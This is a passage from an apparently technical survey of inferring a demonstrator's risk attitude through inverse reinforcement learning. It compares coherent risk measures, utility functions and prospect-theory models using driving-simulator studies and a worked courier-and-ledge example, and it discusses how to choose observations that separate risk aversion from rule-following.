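A higher β means fewer mistakes. The algorithm works backwards from the last stage, much as McPherson and colleagues do, but uses the risk measure instead of the expected value. It then adjusts the sides of the envelope and the cost weights to make the observed trajectories as likely as possible. This gives up the guaranteed outer bound and the convergence theorem so that a computer can solve the problem.

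### The driving study

Singh and colleagues tested the likelihood method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant followed a lead car that the researchers described as an "erratic driver". Every 1.5 seconds, the car randomly did nothing, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The researchers told participants about the four manoeuvres and their timing, but not the probabilities.

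After about a minute of practice, each participant drove for one minute to provide training data and another minute for the test. The researchers divided the test drive into 51 segments of 1.5 seconds and predicted each one separately.

The cost function had six features, which penalised being less than 2.5 metres behind the leader, being further back, moving at a different speed, changing acceleration abruptly, being out of line with the leader and leaving the road. The model planned two manoeuvres ahead, with 15 possible trajectories for the first stage and 5 for the second. Its envelope had an upper and a lower bound on the probability of each manoeuvre.

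The comparison model used the same features and also fitted their weights, but minimised expected cost under the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the leader more accurately for all ten participants, reducing errors by 2.6% to 22%, with an average of about 11%. It also predicted relative speed more accurately for nine of the ten.

The researchers describe three of the drivers in detail:

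| Driver | Fitted envelope | Reduction in distance error | Reduction in speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Braking likely, acceleration unlikely | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| 5 | Braking very unlikely, acceleration uncertain | 13.3% | 14.3% |
| 4 | Narrow, with no clear bias | 2.6% | −0.3% |

Driver 2 stayed about six car-lengths behind the leader on average, and driver 4 about three. In driver 2's envelope, the probability of braking ranged from roughly 0.5 to 0.85, while the true value was 0.3. Singh and colleagues interpret this as strong risk aversion and doubt about how often the leader would brake.

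The risk-sensitive model did best when the cars were close together, where prediction matters most. In one segment where driver 2 was less than four car-lengths behind, it gave a probability of about 0.89 that driver 2 would brake, and driver 2 did. The risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further. The risk-sensitive model did clearly worse than the risk-neutral one in four segments, all with the cars far apart. In some of these, it predicted that driver 2 would brake about 1.5 seconds earlier than the driver actually did.

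These results are good evidence against the risk-neutral model, especially since the predictions were for data the learner hadn't seen. They are much weaker evidence that risk aversion explains the caution, because the study included no other model of cautious behavior for comparison.

### Would a minimum gap explain the same driving?

The instructions required participants to follow the leader as closely as possible, with the constraint that they stay behind it and avoid any collision. Someone who takes "avoid any collision" literally will stay far enough back that no manoeuvre can cause a crash. A driver who isn't sure how far that is may choose a large gap and stick to it. For example, driving instructors often teach a two-second gap, which is 25 metres at 45 km/h.

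The researchers did not fit such a rule. Their cost function contains a critical distance, but they set it to 2.5 metres for every driver. The risk-neutral model could vary the penalty for closeness, but not the distance at which it began. The researchers could have tested a simple alternative, a risk-neutral driver with a personal critical distance of 20 or 25 metres.

The other two driving studies each used one critical point for all participants, and neither fitted a minimum-gap rule as a rival explanation. Majumdar and colleagues put the critical point at the leader's own position. Chen and colleagues set it to 7 metres in a later simulator study.

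Singh and colleagues argue that adjusting the cost weights can't replace a risk measure. They say the two models' weights for driver 2 were very similar but their predictions were quite different. However, the weight on being too close was about twice as high in the risk-sensitive model (0.092 compared with 0.047). Their argument also applies only to the features they chose, none of which could represent a preferred gap of six car-lengths.

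A minimum gap of about five car-lengths would explain several results for driver 2. It predicts braking when the gap falls below four, and predicting that braking was the risk-sensitive model's clearest success. It gives the driver no reason to brake early at five or six car-lengths, where the model wrongly predicted braking. But it doesn't explain the end of the test, when the driver braked harder than the model predicted at about six car-lengths.

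Driver 5's behavior is harder to explain by risk sensitivity. This driver often braked early to keep what the researchers call a "safe" distance, even though the fitted envelope gave a very low probability to the leader braking. Someone who expects the leader to speed up would normally have less reason to hang back. A rule about distance explains the early braking more directly, though the study can't show that the driver had one.

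The test also didn't check whether the model could explain why driver 2 kept such a large gap. Each prediction started from the driver's actual position and covered only the next 1.5 seconds. Driving on its own, the fitted model might have settled at a different distance. Its closeness penalty applies only when the gap is under 2.5 metres, and it plans only three seconds ahead. For a 25-metre gap to shrink that much in three seconds, the leader would have to brake hard, slowing by about 5 metres per second every second while the follower held its speed. Unless the leader braked that hard, the penalty would have little effect on the model's plans at 25 metres, or about six car-lengths.

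The drivers may also have been wrong about the probabilities. The risk-neutral model used the true values, which the drivers didn't know. A risk-neutral driver who believed that the leader braked 60% of the time might behave much like driver 2. Singh and colleagues could have tested this by fitting a single set of probabilities for each driver, which is an envelope with only one point. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the envelope's width and how much from its position.

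Driver 2's envelope suggests that an envelope's position matters. A CVaR envelope contains the true probabilities for every α, but this one excludes the true braking probability of 0.3, so CVaR with accurate beliefs can't produce it. Mistaken beliefs could, as could a less symmetrical coherent risk measure or a rule that the fitted model approximated.

The earlier study contains better evidence that some drivers respond to risk. In its simulator, the leader made a manoeuvre every two seconds, and a timer counted down to the next one. One driver dropped back just before each manoeuvre and then moved close again. A constant minimum gap doesn't predict this pattern, although a rule about how far back to be when the timer runs out would. The researchers warned participants of "significant penalties" for passing the leader but didn't absolutely ban collisions, so participants had a reason to weigh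 the risk against their score. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance better for eight of the ten drivers.

Majumdar and colleagues expected that, without the timer, risk-averse drivers might keep a large but constant distance instead. Such a driver would look just like one following a minimum-gap rule.

### How an envelope absorbs a constraint

The three-manoeuvre example shows how this confusion arises. A risk-neutral driver who knows that each manoeuvre has probability 1/3 would choose a gap of 4.67 car-lengths without any rule. If the driver has a rule never to follow at less than 6, the gap will be exactly 6.

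A learner given only the costs then makes the cut we worked out earlier, a ≤ 1/3. The remaining region predicts a gap of 6, so the fit is perfect. The region includes the distribution with a 2/3 probability of braking, which accounts for the large gap in the learner's model. But this driver is neither risk-averse nor wrong about the leader. The driver is following a rule about distance, which the learner wrongly models as a belief about braking.

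This can happen whenever some set of probabilities would make the observed action optimal. In the example, the ideal gaps range from 2 to 8, so the learner can fit any minimum gap in that range. No belief would make a gap of 9 optimal, so the linear program would have no solution. The same would happen if slower traffic halved the ideal gaps to 1, 2 and 4 while the driver stayed at 6. Either result would show that the learner's model was wrong.

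Fitting CVaR instead would expose the problem sooner, because it can't produce a gap of more than 5 in this example if the learner uses the true probabilities. Allowing any envelope lets the method capture unusual attitudes to risk, but the learner can then mistake a constraint for a risk attitude.

A constraint is harder to detect when the cost weights are unknown. If the car ahead slows down, a driver with a minimum gap will brake to restore it, and the learner may fit this as a high cost on being close. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes more generally that the features used in reward inference "inevitably miss factors the expert cared about". If a minimum gap is one of those factors, the learner has to account for its effects through the weights and the envelope.

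The method in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) still treats avoidance as evidence of risk. It learns a detailed map of risk from videos of people, using the regions they avoid and the detours they take. If people stay off a lawn because of a sign, such a method could mark the lawn as dangerous unless its prior knowledge corrects the mistake.

The likelihood method in the main driving study is particularly vulnerable because it always produces a solution. Boltzmann choice gives every trajectory on the list some probability, so the algorithm returns a best-fitting envelope for any behavior and treats whatever the envelope can't explain as noise. A driver who stayed six car-lengths back in slow traffic would still receive an envelope, even if no belief about the leader could justify that distance. The only sign of a problem would be a poor fit, and the learner would need another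 model to compare it with.

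## Fitting a risk attitude with utility functions and return distributions

Translation invariance and positive homogeneity exclude some ordinary human behaviour, though they seem harmless as rules for setting a deposit. Suppose the courier has already lost an hour to a road closure before choosing a route. The delay adds 60 minutes to both routes, so it can't change the choice under a coherent risk measure, but many people would choose differently once they were an hour late.

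For example, a courier might minimise the average square of the total time. On a normal morning, the safe path scores 14² = 196 and the ledge scores 0.98 × 10² + 0.02 × 110² = 340, so the courier takes the safe path. After the lost hour, the safe path scores 74² = 5,476 and the ledge scores 0.98 × 70² + 0.02 × 170² = 5,380, so the courier takes the ledge. No coherent risk measure can reproduce both choices.

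Positive homogeneity prevents a coherent risk measure from capturing a risk attitude that changes with the size of the stakes. Someone might toss a coin to win €12 or lose €10, but refuse to toss it to win €120,000 or lose €100,000. A coherent measure of the second bet is 10,000 times its measure of the first, so someone who uses one must accept both bets or refuse both.

The argument about the lost hour works only if the loss was certain before the courier made a plan. Suppose instead that a 100-minute delay occurs on 5% of mornings, and the courier plans for all mornings at once using CVaR at α = 0.1. The worst tenth of mornings includes every delayed one, and CVaR depends only on the average over that tenth, so the best plan takes the ledge after a delay and the safe path otherwise. Its CVaR is 63 minutes, compared with 64 for always taking the safe path. A learner that sees choices change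 with earlier luck therefore can't rule out CVaR, unless the courier applies it one stage at a time.

### Utility of the total reward

Lazzati and Metelli replace the risk measure with a utility function U, which assigns a value to each possible total reward. The demonstrator chooses the policy with the highest average utility:

maximise E[U(total reward)]

U always increases with the total. A concave U makes the demonstrator risk-averse, as in Skalse and Abate's example. A linear U makes them risk-neutral, and a convex U makes them risk-seeking.

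Their motivating example is a choice between €50 for certain and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. If the chance of winning is 40%, a square-root utility produces this pattern. For someone with nothing, the €50 has a utility of √50 ≈ 7.1 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.4 × √150 ≈ 4.9. For someone with €1,000, the corresponding values are 32.40 and 32.54.

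The demonstrator's policy can therefore depend on both the current state and the reward collected so far. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem in which half the runs begin with a reward of 1 and the rest with nothing, and the agent later chooses between a gamble and a certain 0.5. Every policy that ignores the first reward has the same average utility, but an agent that gambles only after receiving the 1 does better. They report a difference of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the numbers in their proof give about 0.4.

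### The feasible set and two algorithms

Lazzati and Metelli assume the reward is known and define the feasible set as all increasing, continuous utilities under which no policy has a higher average utility than the demonstrator's. Changing the scale of a utility U doesn't affect any choice, so they fix its value at the lowest and highest total rewards.

For the courier, let U be 1 for a 10-minute trip and 0 for a 110-minute one. The ledge then has an average utility of 0.98. The courier's choice of the detour implies that U is at least 0.98 for a 14-minute trip, whereas for a risk-neutral courier it would be 0.96. At other durations, U can take any values that decrease as the trip gets longer.

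The first algorithm, CATY-UL, tests whether a given utility is in the feasible set. It estimates the average utility of the demonstrated trips and the highest average utility that any policy could achieve. It accepts the utility if the gap between the two, summed over all environments, is below a threshold. For the risk-neutral utility, the gap is 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02.

The second algorithm, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility that fits:

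1. Start with a guess and find the best policy for it.
2. Compare how often that policy and the demonstrator reach each total.
3. Lower the utility of totals that the policy reaches more often, and raise the utility of those that the demonstrator reaches more often.
4. Replace the result with the nearest increasing function that isn't too steep, and repeat.

If the first guess is risk-neutral, the best policy takes the ledge, so the algorithm raises the utility of a 14-minute trip. It outputs the average of the utilities from all rounds.

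Both algorithms have to include the total reward so far in the state when planning. The number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task, so Lazzati and Metelli round the rewards to a grid.

### Fifteen people and a five-step game

To test the model, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would play a game with five steps and four levels. At each step, a player could collect the level's standard payment and stay there, collect double that amount with a 1-in-5 chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a 1-in-3 chance of moving up. The standard payments were €0, €30, €100 and €500. The participants answered for 33 situations that differed in level, step and money earned so far.

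For 10 of the 15 participants, the choice at a given level and step depended on the money earned so far. This result is evidence against models in which only the current state matters, but weaker evidence for expected utility. The count would include anyone who answered inconsistently, and participants only described what they would do. Some may have been planning as the CVaR courier did for delayed mornings.

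In a second analysis, Lazzati and Metelli compared particular utility functions by calculating how far each participant's policy fell short of the best possible average utility under each function.

| Utility | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| Participant's own, from questions about single gambles | 22% |
| Straight line (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

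One square-root utility curve for everyone fitted better than the utilities measured from each person's own answers. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people can't apply their utility for single decisions to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this game. Either way, a utility measured in one setting may not predict the same person's choices in another. For three participants, the shortfall was only about 1% under each of the risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking curves, so their answers hardly narrowed down their attitude to risk.

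### How many environments the learner needs

The courier's detour leaves most of U undetermined. If the safe path takes 35 minutes instead of 14, the prediction depends on U at 35 minutes, where two functions that both fit the original detour can differ. A courier who minimises squared time has a utility of 0.91 there, which is below 0.98, and so takes the ledge. A courier who mainly cares about arriving within the hour might have a utility of 0.99 and stay on the safe path.

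Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can happen when either the dynamics or the rewards change. In their example of changed dynamics, the demonstrator prefers a lottery that pays 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability to an even chance of 0.25 or 0.75. Two utilities fit this choice, and they differ only in the value of 0.75, which is 0.02 under one and 0.99 under the other. The second lottery then changes to a 30% chance of 1 and otherwise 0. The demonstrator should switch to it under the first utility (expected utility of 0.597 compared with 0.505) but stay with the first lottery under the second utility (0.748 compared with 0.597).

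Inferring the wrong utility function can mislead an imitator even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a demonstrator chooses a guaranteed return of 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1. Under one utility function that fits this choice, the two options are equally good, so an imitator that adopts it may gamble. Under another that also fits, 0.5 is worth almost as much as 1. If the second is correct, gambling loses about 91% of the achievable utility.

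Demonstrations from several environments help, because U has to fit them all. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner could identify U exactly if it saw all the optimal policies for every possible dynamics and reward. Their proof uses the standard gamble, a method from decision theory that offers the demonstrator a choice between a certain total and a gamble on a better or worse one, and varies the odds until the demonstrator is indifferent. For example, if the courier is indifferent between the 14-minute path and a ledge with a 0.8% chance of a fall, U at 14 minutes must be 0.992. Repeating this for every total would give the whole curve, but no real learner will see infinitely many environments.

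Noisy choices contain more information than deterministic ones. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) considers a decision-maker who follows a Boltzmann rule, so the log-odds of choosing one lottery over another are proportional to the difference in their expected utilities. If there are K possible outcomes, and the utilities of the best and worst are fixed at 1 and 0, the exact choice probabilities for K sufficiently different lotteries can identify the remaining utilities, provided the menus overlap enough to link all the lotteries. This result depends on the noise model being right.

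### When nothing is random

Under deterministic dynamics, each policy leads to a single total return, so the best policy is the one with the highest return, whatever the shape of the demonstrator's utility U. Coherent risk measures give the same result because the risk of a guaranteed cost is the cost itself.

Suppose someone builds a railing that makes falls impossible. A courier who minimises a coherent risk measure or maximises an increasing utility will now take the ledge. If the courier still takes the long path, risk aversion can't be the reason, provided the courier trusts the railing and the learner's reward function is correct. The courier may have a rule against the ledge. A courier who dislikes heights would also stay away, but in that case the reward function is wrong because it omits the dislike.

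While falls remain possible, a utility function can fit rule-following behavior, much as an envelope can. Suppose a courier who is forbidden to use the ledge takes a 109-minute path instead. The learner can still fit a utility that stays at 0.98 or more up to 109 minutes and drops to 0 at 110. This utility implies that the courier would hardly mind losing 99 minutes but could not bear to lose 100, which should make us suspect that the model is wrong. If the safe path takes 111 minutes and the courier still avoids the ledge, no increasing utility fits, because the ledge is faster even with a fall.

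### An earlier model based on prospect theory

Ratliff and Mazumdar took a different approach in 2017. Their model in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* draws on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point y₀:

v(y) = k₊ (y − y₀)^ζ₊ if y > y₀

v(y) = −k₋ (y₀ − y)^ζ₋ if y ≤ y₀

A larger k₋ gives losses more weight relative to gains. If the exponents ζ₊ and ζ₋ are below 1, the agent is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, which is the usual finding in experiments on one-off decisions.

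The reference point does not make earlier gains and losses matter, because the model applies v to surprises and not to the total. After each step, the agent compares the reward it received, plus the estimated value of the next state, with what it had expected. It applies v to this difference, the surprise, and uses the result to update its estimate. In the simplest case, an action's value settles where the transformed surprises average zero.

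For the courier, suppose the reference point is zero surprise and both exponents are 1. If the courier expects the ledge to take 14 minutes, 98% of trips are 4 minutes better and 2% are 96 minutes worse. The good surprises contribute 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 and the bad ones 0.02 × 96 = 1.92. They balance if a minute of bad surprise counts 2.04 times as much as a minute of good surprise, and any higher ratio explains the detour. Having already lost an hour doesn't change these surprises, so this courier would still take the safe path.

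The model therefore keeps translation invariance, but it doesn't require positive homogeneity. One of Ratliff and Mazumdar's examples is the entropic risk measure, which for a cost Z is

(1/λ) × ln E[exp(λZ)]

With λ = 0.02, the ledge counts as 16 minutes, so the courier takes the 14-minute safe path. If every time is halved, the ledge counts as 6.7 minutes and the safe path takes 7, so the courier takes the ledge. Minimising this measure is the same as maximising an exponential utility of the total. Exponential and linear utilities are the only ones in Lazzati and Metelli's model for which a guaranteed earlier gain or loss never changes a choice.

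Ratliff and Mazumdar's model has only a few parameters, each with a clear meaning, but it assumes noisy choices that depend only on the current state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) argues that ignoring the past limits how fully a learner can capture a demonstrator's risk preferences.

### Inferring the rewards instead of the attitude

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) infers how the rewards vary instead of the attitude to risk, which it fixes in advance.

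Wu and colleagues' method gives each action in each state a distribution of rewards. It adjusts these distributions so that the demonstrator's total reward comes as close as possible to dominating that of the learner's current policy. One distribution dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given total, so anyone with an increasing utility function would like it at least as much. The learner then updates its policy to maximise a chosen risk measure of its total reward, by default CVaR at α = 0.05, and the method repeats both steps. They leave learning the risk measure from the demonstrations to future work.

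In one test, a risk-averse agent moved around a grid with two rewarding goals, one of which had a highly variable reward. It chose the more reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From these runs, the method inferred that both goals were rewarding and that the reward for the less-chosen goal varied more. It could infer this variability without observing any rewards only because it assumed that the agent was risk-averse. A risk-neutral agent might have produced the same ten runs if it found the less-chosen goal slightly less rewarding.

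In the ledge example, the assumed α determines how likely a fall must be to explain the detour. Suppose the learner knows that a fall adds 100 minutes but not how likely it is. If the learner assumes α = 0.05, any fall probability above 0.2% explains the detour, but if it assumes α = 0.5, the probability must be above 2%.

The method imitates well. On a simulated running robot with random penalties for high speed, Wu and colleagues report an average score of 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for copying the expert's actions directly. They also found that the choice of risk measure made little difference as long as it wasn't too far from the expert's. This makes the method more useful for imitation, but it also means we can infer little about the expert's exact risk attitude from good imitation.

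*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers the risk measure from an agent's choices over many rounds. The candidates are distortion riskmetrics, which weight outcomes by their rank and include CVaR and value at risk. The algorithm could tentatively identify the right candidate after about 100 rounds, even when the simulated agent chose its preferred option only 60% of the time. In another test, the agent's true measure was not among the candidates, and the probability assigned to a similar one converged to 1, so a learner can become certain of a risk measure that the demonstrator doesn't use.

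### Choosing a model

The choice of model depends mainly on which changes in circumstances alter the demonstrator's decisions.

| Model | Can a certain earlier delay change the choice? | Can doubling every time change it? | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent risk measure | No | No | Risk envelope |
| Entropic risk measure | No | Yes | λ |
| Ratliff and Mazumdar | No | Yes, for most parameters | Weights and exponents for gains and losses |
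| Lazzati and Metelli | Yes, for most utilities | Yes, for most utilities | Set of utilities |
| Wu and colleagues, with CVaR | No | No | Reward distributions |

A coherent measure is a reasonable choice when the stakes are similar throughout and the demonstrator starts each task afresh. It is also better suited to a demonstrator who may be wrong about the odds, since an envelope can represent a mistaken belief. Lazzati and Metelli weight each outcome by its true probability, so in their model only the shape of U can account for the resulting caution.

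Expected utility works better when the demonstrator is working towards a total, such as a day's earnings or a delivery deadline, and the learner can observe that total. The learner then has to decide when to start counting. If a courier thinks in whole days but the learner resets the total after each delivery, the courier's choices will seem inconsistent. If the total doesn't matter but the stakes vary widely, the entropic measure is simpler, with only one parameter to fit. Ratliff and Mazumdar's model suits demonstrators who react more strongly to bad surprises than to good ones.

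The method of Wu and colleagues is useful only if someone already has a good idea of the demonstrator's risk attitude and wants to learn the rewards. If the only goal is to imitate the demonstrator in the same environment, the learner may not need a model of risk. It can copy the policy directly, or look for a policy that produces the same distribution of total rewards.

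## Choosing observations that separate the explanations

The courier's daily detour fits all three explanations, and more detours like it would too. To tell the explanations apart, the learner has to see which route the courier chooses after something about the ledge or the safe path has changed.

### Five changed situations

The table compares a risk-averse courier using CVaR at α = 0.1, a courier with a chance constraint of ψ = 0.01, and a courier with a ban on the ledge. The two constraint-following couriers consider only travel time, so they take the ledge whenever their constraint allows it.

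| Situation | Chance of a fall | Minutes a fall adds | Safe path | CVaR of ledge | Risk-averse | Chance constraint | Ban on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 100 | 14 | 30 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| A: grit on the ledge | 0.1% | 100 | 14 | 11 | Ledge | Ledge | Detour |
| B: long detour | 2% | 100 | 60 | 30 | Ledge | Detour | Detour |
| C: net below the ledge | 2% | 5 | 14 | 11 | Ledge | Detour | Detour |
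| D: rare but terrible fall | 0.5% | 10,000 | 14 | 510 | Detour | Ledge | Detour |
| E: railing | 0 | – | 14 | 10 | Ledge | Ledge | Detour |

E separates two kinds of ban. In A to D, a courier who must never risk a fall makes the same choices as one who must never use the ledge, because a fall is possible in all four. In E the ledge has a railing, so only the courier banned from the ledge itself still has to take the detour.

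D works only because the chance-constrained courier ignores the time lost to falls. If that courier counted it, the ledge would average 10 + 0.005 × 10,000 = 60 minutes, and all three couriers would take the detour. A better test uses a fall that adds 400 minutes, again with a probability of 0.5%. The ledge then has the same mean (12) and the same CVaR (30) as today, so the risk-averse courier still avoids it. The chance-constrained courier takes it whether or not that courier counts the time lost to falls.

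### What to vary

Let p be the chance of a fall, c the minutes it adds, and d the extra minutes the safe path takes. The risk-averse courier takes the ledge if

p × c / α < d (for p ≤ α)

The chance-constrained courier takes it if p ≤ ψ, whatever c and d are. The courier with the ban never takes it.

Changing the severity c or the time d added by avoiding the ledge can therefore affect only the risk-averse courier. Changing the probability p can affect every courier except the one with the ban. Lowering p while raising c to keep their product the same doesn't change the risk-averse courier's choice, so it tests only the limit. The 400-minute fall uses this method. Removing the randomness removes any risk-based reason to avoid the ledge.

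These changes are most useful when made one at a time. If the city spreads grit on the ledge and hangs a net below it in the same week, and the courier then starts using the ledge, we can rule out the ban but can't tell whether the courier is risk-averse or has a limit.

The numbers in the table also assume that α is 0.1. A courier with α below 0.04 would refuse the ledge in B, and one with α below 0.025 would also refuse it in A and C, just like the courier with the ban. Stronger versions of B and C avoid this problem. If the safe path takes 150 minutes, the ledge is faster even with a fall. It is also faster if the net limits the delay from a fall to 3 minutes, because the ledge then takes at most 13 minutes. A courier who still takes the detour in either case must have a reason other than risk aversion.

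Creating situation B is dangerous, because it invites a risk-averse courier onto a ledge where one trip in fifty ends in a fall. Adding grit or a good net is much safer, and observing the couriers after each change is enough to tell all three apart. The risk-averse courier uses the ledge after either change, the chance-constrained courier only after the grit is added, and the courier with the ban after neither. However, the chance-constrained courier's limit may apply to injuries rather than falls. In that case, the courier would accept a fall into a net, and the learner would need something like B, perhaps in a simulator, to detect the limit.

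### Weighing four choices

Suppose the courier takes the ledge in A, B and C and the detour in D. Give the three explanations equal prior probability, and assume that every courier makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. The risk-averse courier would have made all four choices on purpose, which has a probability of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. Each of the other two would have had to make three mistakes, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009. The probability of risk aversion is therefore

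0.6561 / (0.6561 + 0.0009 + 0.0009) ≈ 99.7%

This figure holds only when the comparison is limited to the two rivals. The two risk-neutral couriers who also valued the ledge at 30 minutes, one because of a tenfold penalty and the other because of a tenfold error about the odds, would make the same four choices. Adding them to the comparison would split the 99.7% three ways.

Now suppose the courier takes the ledge only in A. This fits the chance constraint if the courier made one mistake in D, or the ban if the one mistake was in A. Each of these explanations then has a probability of about 47%, and risk aversion has the remaining 5%. More questions of the same kind might break the tie, but the tie could also mean that none of the three explanations is right.

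One possibility is a mixed demonstrator, with a 1% limit and risk aversion about whatever the limit allows. Another is a limit that tightens with severity, allowing a 1% chance of an ordinary fall but a much smaller chance of a fall that loses the courier a week. The simplest possibility is an ordinary limit lower than we assumed. With a limit of 0.2% (ψ = 0.002), the courier would accept the 0.1% risk in A and refuse the other three.

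Two more questions can separate these. The first gives the ledge a 0.3% chance of a 100-minute fall. Its CVaR is then 13 minutes, so the mixed courier takes it. The courier whose limit tightens with severity also takes it, but the one with ψ = 0.002 refuses. The second question repeats D with a safe path of 600 minutes. The mixed courier now takes the ledge, because 510 is less than 600, but the courier whose limit tightens with severity still refuses.

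The tie also disappears if the learner treats α and ψ as unknown. Today's detour is consistent with any α below 0.5 and any ψ below 0.02. If we spread the prior evenly over these ranges and average the likelihoods, the probability of the chance constraint rises to 69%, the ban falls to 26%, and risk aversion stays at 5%. The chance constraint gains because values of ψ from 0.1% to 0.5%, a fifth of its range, predict all four choices. For the first set of choices, the same averaging barely changes the result, and risk aversion still gets 99.5%.

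A learner that doesn't consider the correct explanation can also become confident in a wrong one, instead of ending with a tie. For example, the courier from the discussion of CVaR limits keeps the CVaR of the minutes lost to falls below 15. This courier takes the ledge in A and C and the detour in B and D. A learner that considers only the three original explanations would give risk aversion a probability of 82% and treat the courier's choice in B as a mistake.

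Repeating the questions helps here because repeated misses in the same situation are a sign that the model is wrong. A single miss isn't alarming, since even a correct model with a 10% error rate misses exactly one choice in four 29% of the time. But if the courier takes the detour in B five times in a row, all five choices would have to be mistakes under the risk-averse model, and the probability of that is 1 in 100,000.

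### Methods that choose the next question

A learner can also calculate which question to ask next. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) describe the dominant criterion, expected information gain. It measures how much the answer is likely to reduce the learner's uncertainty.

With equal priors and a 10% error rate, asking about any one of the five changed situations gives about 0.48 bits of information, while observing today's choice again gives none. If the courier takes a detour in B, asking about A or D next gives 0.53 bits, but asking about C gives only 0.12 because C separates the same couriers as B.

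Three papers present active methods for parts of this problem. Chen and colleagues try to avoid redundant cuts to the risk envelope. The direction of a cut depends on the chosen action's cost under each disturbance, and their learner controls the disturbances, for example by driving the lead car. It keeps a list of the directions of past cuts that removed part of the envelope. For each disturbance it could cause next, it simulates random responses and computes the directions of the resulting cuts. It then favours disturbances whose cuts would differ most in direction from those on the list.

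In one example, the disturbance that the active version drew after seven demonstrations led to a cut in a region that an ordinary run hadn't explored after 47. Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods on six randomly generated system-expert pairs, with 30 runs of 100 steps for each. The active version's prediction error fell faster and varied less between runs.

The researchers analysed a continuous session afterwards rather than testing the active version on people, because participants tend to change their driving style between sessions. At the stage that produced the most important cut for one driver, the method would have chosen acceleration with a probability of 42% and a steady speed with a probability of 38%. That is weak support, since the two probabilities are so close.

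Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, start with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure built from CVaRs at different levels. The learner sets the outcome probabilities of two options, and the agent picks one. The learner then lowers each candidate's probability according to its regret, the extra risk that the agent's choice would carry under that candidate.

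The learner looks for a question where two candidates rank different options first. It scores the question by multiplying their regrets, where a candidate's regret is how much worse the other's choice is by its own measure. For example, today's ledge counts as 30 minutes under CVaR at α = 0.1 and as 16.7 minutes under CVaR at α = 0.3. If the learner could set the length of the safe path, the best question would make it 23.3 minutes, halfway between the two values. Each candidate's regret would then be 6.7 minutes.

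Cheng and colleagues also explain why the costs in these questions must take at least three values. Suppose the courier has to choose between two ledges of the same length, and a fall from either adds 100 minutes. Every possible trip takes 10 or 110 minutes, so the courier will choose the less slippery ledge whatever α is. Today's choice reveals something about α only because the safe path adds a third value, 14 minutes.

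In simulations with 36 candidates and 500 possible questions, a learner asking random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the agent's risk attitude. The learner was much faster when it chose which questions to ask.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies the same idea to prohibitions. The learner fits a Gaussian process to the points where demonstrations touch the unknown constraint, then samples several plausible constraints from it. It finds the point on each sampled constraint's boundary where its uncertainty is highest. It requests a demonstration with the start and goal on either side of that point, so that the shortest permitted path is likely to bend around it. In the courier example, the learner would choose two addresses so that the direct route between them grazes the edge of a suspected forbidden area.

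The learner repeats this with the new demonstrations. The paper compares this method with choosing starts and goals at random and measures how often each learned constraint correctly classifies a point as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated test | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
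| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

In the unicycle tests, most of the gain came from points near obstacle boundaries. If one of those boundaries is actually the edge of the courier's safety margin, better questions will only locate that edge more precisely.

Each of these three methods searches within one family of explanations. Chen and colleagues assume a coherent risk measure with a fixed envelope, Cheng and colleagues assume that the agent minimises one of the listed risk measures, and the third method assumes a hard constraint and deterministic dynamics. None of them could be used to choose a question that tests whether the courier is risk-averse or following a rule.

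More recent methods have widened the families without combining them. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, use adaptive questions to narrow down the value and probability-weighting functions of prospect theory. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes value at risk among its candidates, which brings it closer to a chance constraint, perhaps too close to tell the two apart. A courier who minimises value at risk at the 1% level makes the same choices as the chance-constrained courier in all five situations. Only the stronger versions of B and C, with the 150-minute path or the 3-minute fall, would separate the two couriers.

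*Online simulator-based experimental design for cognitive model selection* (2023) chooses questions that help decide between models. A typical question offers a choice between a 25% chance of €100 and a 99% chance of €25. The candidate models are expected utility, a weighted version of it, and two forms of prospect theory. All four describe attitudes to risk, so a constraint-following model would have to be added as a fifth. We know of no obstacle in principle to adding one, because a posterior calculation like the one above needs only the probability of each choice under each model.

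### Questions that a wrong model makes look useless

Searching within one family is risky if the demonstrator doesn't belong to it. Suppose a learner assumes CVaR, can change the length of the safe path, and is watching a courier with a ban. If the courier detours when the safe path takes 60 minutes, the learner infers that α is below 0.04. If the courier still detours at 100 minutes, the learner infers that α is below about 0.022 and will conclude that the courier is extremely risk-averse.

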